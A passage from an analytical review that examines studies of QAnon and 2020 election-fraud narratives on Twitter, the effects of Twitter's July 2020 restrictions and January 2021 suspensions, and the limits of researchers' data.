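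The study does provide a useful check on the Partnership's account of timing, because its tweets came from a separate collection and the dates could have turned out differently. For instance, #stopthesteal could have been just as common in August as in November, but it wasn't.

The two accounts differ on how the stories joined. The Partnership described one overarching story, writing that false and misleading claims "coalesced into the meta-narrative of a 'stolen election'", while Vishnuprasad and colleagues found two. Their data sources probably explain much of this difference. The Partnership covered only misinformation about voting and the election, and 72% of the cases it processed concerned attempts to delegitimize the result. It described QAnon mainly as a community that adopted election theories. Vishnuprasad and colleagues included nine QAnon hashtags in their list, so QAnon was much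 more likely to appear as a separate story.

The Partnership also offers an explanation of how the fraud story formed, which a hashtag network can't provide. In its account, ordinary users posted about isolated incidents, sometimes out of honest concern, and influencers with verified accounts combined them into a story of systematic fraud. Sharpiegate, for example, began with a misunderstanding. Conservative influencers such as Charlie Kirk and Dinesh D'Souza spread questions and claims about it on November 4, and the Maricopa County protests began that evening. "Stop the Steal" was broad enough to cover this complaint and many others. On this account, the stories came together because prominent people kept putting them under one slogan, and their audiences didn't need any history with QAnon.

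### What evidence about individuals would look like

The most direct test would follow accounts over time. Anyone who still has the original tweets could check how many of the QAnon accounts that Sharma and colleagues identified posted election-fraud claims after November 3. To test the claim in the Tech Policy Press review, they would also have to count how many election deniers had promoted QAnon before the vote. A comparison with equally active Trump supporters who had shown no interest in QAnon would show whether QAnon made any difference. Even this would track only what people posted, and as the Partnership points out, someone who engages with a false claim doesn't necessarily believe it.

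Accounts from people who knew the believers can reveal more about their beliefs. In *Beyond the Rabbit Hole*, Doan, Russo and De Francisci Morales (2026) analyzed 12,747 posts from July 2019 to December 2024 on r/QAnonCasualties, a Reddit support group for people who feel they have lost someone to QAnon or similar beliefs. The researchers used software to find recurring topics, then sorted them into conditions before radicalization, triggers, and beliefs and behavior afterward.

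COVID-19 lockdowns were the most common trigger, in 2,402 posts, compared with 181 for Trump's election. No trigger could be identified in 1,714 posts. The most common prior condition was a conservative political identity, in 1,489 posts. These posts suggest that many relatives saw the pandemic as the turning point, which is consistent with #plandemic being among the QAnon hashtags.

Doan and colleagues classed election fraud as a belief that people held after radicalization, but this does not supply the missing evidence that QAnon came first. They assigned each topic to a phase as a whole and did not work out when each person came to believe the election was stolen, so someone who doubted the result first and discovered Q later would look the same in their data. The posts also can't be used to estimate what share of election deniers came from QAnon. The group attracts people distressed enough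 to seek support and focuses on QAnon and related conspiracy beliefs, so a relative who thought the election was stolen but had no interest in Q would be much less likely to appear there.

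## What Twitter's restrictions and suspensions changed

Twitter acted against these communities on a large scale twice. In July 2020, it mostly made QAnon content harder to find. In January 2021, it suspended tens of thousands of accounts, but this was days after the attack on the Capitol, so only the July measures could have affected what happened before it.

### July 2020: the slogans faded but the accounts kept tweeting

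On July 21 Twitter removed some QAnon accounts, limited many more and barred QAnon terms from trends and search. To see what followed, Sharma and colleagues tracked roughly 74,000 right-leaning accounts that had used at least one of 30 QAnon keywords in their own posts between June 20 and September 6. They estimated that this group included 88% of the QAnon promoters who had used the keywords. Most of the others were among 10,085 accounts whose politics the researchers could not determine.

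They then took the 10,000 hashtags that the group used most and fitted a line to the daily use of each:

y = mx + b + βI(x > x₀)

Here y is how often the group used the hashtag on day x, relative to all its tweets that day. The slope m captures any steady trend, and b is the starting level. The cutoff x₀ is the end of the week in which Twitter announced its measures. I(x > x₀) is 0 up to the cutoff and 1 after it, so β measures a sudden jump or drop at that point. This is a simple form of regression discontinuity design.

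The drop was 1.51 for #wwg1wga and 0.90 for #qanon, apparently measured in percentages of tweets. If x counts days from June 20, the fitted line for #wwg1wga falls at the cutoff from about 3.3 uses per 100 tweets to about 1.8. Other hashtags rose, including #walkawayfromdemocrats (by 0.14) and #nomailinvoting (by 0.05, roughly a fivefold increase from a very low level).

Sharma and colleagues interpret the new hashtags as a way around the restrictions. That may be true of some of them, but the increases were small, and the 20 largest add up to 1.26, less than the drop in #wwg1wga alone. Political news could also explain several of them. #hermancain refers to a Republican politician who died on July 30, and #vppick and #heelsupharris fit Biden's choice of Kamala Harris as running mate on August 11. The Democratic and Republican conventions followed in the second half of August. Because the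 equation allows for only one jump, anything that made a hashtag more popular in August would also raise its β. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for such events.

Chance alone could also explain some of the results, since about 500 of 10,000 hashtags would pass the usual 5% significance test even if nothing had changed. The drops in #wwg1wga and #qanon are more convincing because they are large and Twitter had targeted terms of this kind.

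The accounts' daily tweets rose by 22.32%, from 295,267 before the measures to 361,176 after them. Each tweet received 12.53% fewer retweets on average, but because the accounts tweeted more, total retweets still rose by about 7% (1.2232 × 0.8747 ≈ 1.07). Replies to the accounts fell by about 6%.

It's hard to say how much of this Twitter caused. The data contain only election-related tweets, so the count would rise if these accounts simply talked more about the candidates as the election approached. Retweets per tweet can also fall because people post more to the same audience. A comparison with other Trump supporters would have helped. If their tweets had risen by 40% over the same weeks, an increase of 22% would suggest that the restrictions had held QAnon accounts back, whereas a rise of only 5% would suggest that the restrictions had failed.

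Accounts created after the measures produced less than 3% of the group's tweets, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that existing accounts kept the activity going. But the group included only accounts that had used a QAnon keyword, so the count would miss anyone who opened a new account and avoided those keywords to escape notice.

### How many users QAnon reached

The same paper is widely cited, by Vishnuprasad and colleagues for example, as showing that around 66% of users active in the online debate interacted with QAnon content. The paper counts accounts as active if they appear in at least 20 of the collected tweets. The 66% is the share of these accounts that either belonged to the QAnon group or had some contact with it through a retweet, quote or reply.

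Sharma and colleagues compared the QAnon group with random sets of 63,000 active accounts, the same size as the group. About 78% of active accounts belonged to a random set or had contact with it, a larger share than for the QAnon group. Without the groups' own members, the shares were about 73% for the random sets and 60% for the QAnon group. Very active accounts retweet and answer one another constantly, so any set of that size will have had contact with most of the rest. Among all 10.4 million accounts in the data, under 15% belonged to the QAnon group or had contact with it.

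Contact with QAnon accounts also includes arguments, and left-leaning accounts wrote about 43% of the replies to QAnon accounts. Retweets and quotes are closer to endorsement. About 72% of right-leaning active accounts had retweeted or quoted a QAnon account at least once, compared with 18% of left-leaning ones. Even these figures don't measure how many people spread QAnon beliefs, because a QAnon account's tweet could be about anything.

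### Promoters lost retweets and amplifiers did not

Wang and colleagues used the same tweets to ask whether the July measures affected some users more than others. They first picked out 6,486 right-leaning users who had posted QAnon content in every one of the five weeks around and before Twitter's action. Then they scored other active users on four measures:

- **Tweets:** the number of QAnon keywords and links to QAnon websites, divided by the user's number of tweets.
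- **Profile:** the share of characters in the user's profile that belonged to QAnon keywords or links.
- **Retweets:** the share of the user's retweets that went to the 6,486 persistent QAnon users.
- **Vocabulary:** the share of the user's words that came from a list of 15,632 terms typical of those persistent users.

The four scores were only weakly correlated, so Wang and colleagues kept them separate. They ran k-means, an algorithm that groups cases with similar scores, and settled on six classes. They also checked which accounts Twitter had suspended by December 2020.

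| Class | Users | Suspended by December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly left-leaning, little QAnon engagement | 640,840 | 5.4% |
| Mostly right-leaning, little QAnon engagement | 210,873 | 7.4% |
| Few tweets of their own, QAnon-like vocabulary | 7,224 | 6.0% |
| Amplifiers, who often retweeted persistent QAnon users | 81,596 | 10.4% |
| Self-declared supporters, with QAnon terms in their profiles | 5,414 | 11.2% |
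| Hyperactive promoters, whose tweets were full of QAnon terms | 1,650 | 17.0% |

Hyperactive promoters were about three times as likely to be suspended as users in the mostly left-leaning class. But QAnon can't have been the reason for most suspensions, because the rates imply about 60,000 suspended accounts, and about 84% of them were in the two large classes with little QAnon engagement. Twitter also suspends accounts for spam and many other reasons. By December, five months after Twitter announced its crackdown, 83% of the hyperactive promoters had not been suspended.

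Wang and colleagues measured support between the classes by counting retweets before and after the July action. Because the classes differ greatly in size, they compared each count with what would be expected by chance, which they estimated by shuffling the class labels among users 1,000 times. After the action, hyperactive promoters received fewer retweets from every class, especially from those most involved with QAnon. Amplifiers kept receiving support from every class except the hyperactive promoters.

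Wang and colleagues suggest that users avoided the promoters because they feared being suspended. Another possible explanation is that fewer people saw the promoters' tweets, which contained terms that Twitter had barred from search. Amplifiers used those terms much less, so the search restriction would have left most of their tweets unaffected.

The way users were classified may exaggerate the contrast. Each user's score covers the whole eleven weeks, and QAnon terms were more common before Twitter acted than after. A user whom Twitter suspended in July would be scored only on the earlier weeks, and so would be more likely to be classed as a hyperactive promoter. That user would also have no new posts in August for others to retweet. Classifying users only by their tweets from before July 21 would avoid this problem.

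### January 2021: who lost their accounts

After the attack, Twitter suspended Trump and more than 70,000 other accounts. On January 10, while the suspensions were still going on, Abilov and colleagues looked up the 2.56 million accounts in their voter-fraud data. Twitter had suspended 99,884 of them, or 3.9%.

Twitter's suspensions were concentrated among promoters of the fraud claims. It had suspended 1% of the detractors, compared with 4.6% and 14.1% of users in the two largest promoter communities. The community with the 14.1% rate was also by far the most active. It had 18.1% of the users in the retweet network but posted 68% of the tweets.

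Twitter suspended accounts linked to QAnon at a higher rate than accounts in any one community. Abilov and colleagues found 50,385 accounts that had tweeted or retweeted a QAnon hashtag or put one in their profile. Twitter had suspended 52.4% of them, or about 26,400 accounts, which was roughly a quarter of all the suspended accounts in the data. Most people who had promoted the fraud claims kept their accounts, even in the community with the highest suspension rate.

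These figures show the accounts' status on a single day. They include suspensions from November and December but not any made after January 10.

### What happened to misinformation afterwards

The best evidence on the effects comes from *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024). The researchers counted tweets with links to websites known for misinformation in a panel of more than 500,000 active US users. They had matched the users to voter registrations, so the panel consisted of real people (Danelski, 2024, *Banning misinformation tweeters improved online discourse*).

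Twitter removed 1,361 members of the panel between January 8 and 12, according to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*. They made up about 0.25% of the panel but had shared 24.13% of its misinformation, so removing them almost necessarily eliminated a large source of such links, at least on Twitter. Scimex puts the average reduction at 103 tweets a day.

Of the users who remained, 26.4% had followed at least one of the removed accounts. Kevin Esterling, one of the researchers, described the study's design in a 2022 talk, *Deplatforming Right-Wing Extremists on Twitter Following the January 6 Insurrection*. The researchers used a sharp regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden break at the date of the suspensions, to study both the removed users and related groups such as their followers. Followers had shared more misinformation than the rest of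 the panel before the suspensions, but Danelski reports that they shared less than the panel's average afterwards.

Many of the worst offenders whom Twitter had not suspended also left. The panel had about 600 "super sharers", the top 0.1% of misinformation sharers, and their number fell by more than half. The number of QAnon sharers fell from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks.

The suspensions came two days after the attack, which makes their effect on followers hard to isolate. Some followers may have stopped sharing fraud claims because the violence shocked them, or because Congress had certified Biden's victory and there was less left to dispute. A change in the data in the second week of January could reflect any of these causes. McCabe and colleagues conclude that the suspensions reduced misinformation, but that they cannot identify the size of the effect. The result for the removed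 accounts is secure because a suspended account can't tweet, while the effect on followers is plausible but much less certain.

The data also cover only Twitter. Manoel Ribeiro, who researches content moderation, told Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, that people who lose their accounts consistently move to platforms such as Telegram and Gab, where an increase might offset the decrease on Twitter. On Twitter itself, *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that content from a community of right-wing US leaders fell sharply after January 8 but later partly recovered.

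### Did the manipulation go undetected?

The Capitol study's evidence does not support the remark, since dropped from its abstract, that the manipulation "went likely undetected by Twitter".

Vishnuprasad and colleagues never checked which accounts Twitter had suspended, and they could analyze only the half or so of the tweets that were still available. If Twitter had suspended nine of every ten coordinated accounts, the downloaded tweets would include only the remaining tenth, and it would look as though Twitter had caught nobody. The researchers themselves attribute most of the missing tweets to Twitter's moderation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Twitter had noticed little.

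An account's survival doesn't show that Twitter overlooked it. Twitter may have noticed the account and decided that it broke no rule, or limited its visibility without removing it, as it did with some 150,000 accounts in July. When Twitter announced those measures, it classed QAnon as harmful coordinated activity, so it had detected some coordination by then. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Release Comprehensive Twitter Dataset of False Claims About the 2020 Election* describes 35 accounts that repeatedly spread such claims. Most were still posting to large audiences, and Twitter had removed only two for breaking its policy on disputed election claims. Accounts that prominent were easy to see, as were those of Lou Dobbs and Tom Fitton, who were at the center of the rapid-retweet network.

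The data show that Twitter had left many of the accounts in place. This reflects poorly on its enforcement but doesn't establish what Twitter knew.

### What the missing tweets do to the results

Losing tweets can only lower the count of rapid retweets, because every pair in the downloaded data was also in the full collection, so the count is a lower bound in that respect. Losing tweets could either lower or raise the count of copypasta tweets, because tweets were compared only within a ten-tweet window. Two similar tweets 15 places apart in the full sequence would be too far apart to compare, but if half the tweets between them disappeared, they would fall within the same window and could count as a match.

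When tweets disappear, the percentage that are copies can rise or fall. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tweets are copies, or 20%, and half of all the tweets then disappear. If 150 of the missing tweets are copies, 50 of the remaining 500 are copies, or 10%. If only 50 of the missing tweets are copies, 150 of the remaining 500 are, or 30%.

The likely direction of the error is clear for some of the study's results. Twitter suspended promoters far more often than detractors, so the promoters' share of users was probably higher than the reported 81.5%. QAnon hashtags probably lost more tweets than election hashtags did. The hashtag network may also understate the links between QAnon and election hashtags. Abilov and colleagues identified QAnon-linked accounts in a collection of tweets about voter fraud, so many of these accounts probably used both kinds of hashtag, and Twitter suspended over half of them.

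On December 17, 2020, Abilov and colleagues downloaded tweets from the same election collection and recovered 92.4% of those from November 6 and 91.1% of those from November 13. Two days can't represent seven months, but both fell at the height of the fraud claims. If they were at all typical, most of the missing tweets disappeared after mid-December.

The January suspensions would explain a good part of the missing half. The 3.9% of accounts that Twitter had suspended by January 10 had posted about 24% of the retweets in the voter-fraud data. Plain retweets also normally disappear with the original tweet, and nine of the ten tweets that promoters retweeted most were Trump's, so losing his account probably erased a great many posts by users who were never suspended. Other users deleted their tweets or made their accounts private. The missing half therefore doesn't measure how much QAnon activity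 or coordination Twitter removed.

### What prompt tracking adds

Pierri, Luceri and colleagues (2023) avoided much of this problem by checking accounts sooner. For *How does Twitter account moderation work?*, they collected 270 million tweets about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the 2022 French presidential election. On May 23, eight days after the collection ended, they asked Twitter for the status of every account in it. They had saved the tweets as people posted them, so they could still study what the suspended accounts had done.

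Twitter had already suspended 14% of the accounts created during the Ukraine collection and about 9% of those created during the French election collection. Twitter didn't disclose when it suspended an account, so Pierri and colleagues estimated the date from the last tweet by or to the account. By that estimate, the median suspended new account lasted one day. Researchers who download tweets months later would never see such accounts.

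The suspended accounts in the Ukraine data had also shared many hashtags for cryptocurrency spam, so a suspension isn't evidence of political manipulation. Checking accounts promptly doesn't reveal why Twitter suspended them, and Pierri and colleagues warn that some active accounts may have behaved just as badly without being caught. But regular checks from July 2020 onward could have shown whether Twitter suspended the Capitol study's coordinated accounts before the attack, after it or not at all.

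### What researchers can get from X now

Twitter, now X, ended free API access for academic researchers in 2023, as Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give researchers access to data. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its transparency and data-access obligations and gave the company six months, until January 2027, to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). X is contesting a €120 million fine under the EU's transparency rules, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government has joined the effort to overturn it.

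Better access to public posts would help researchers study future elections, but they can study the tweets Twitter removed in 2020 and 2021 only if someone saved them at the time. Abilov and colleagues kept about 1.2 million tweets and 6.2 million retweets from the accounts Twitter had suspended by January 10, and offered an anonymized version to published academic researchers on request. Running the Capitol study's two coordination methods on this data would show how much of the fast retweeting and copying came from accounts Twitter removed.
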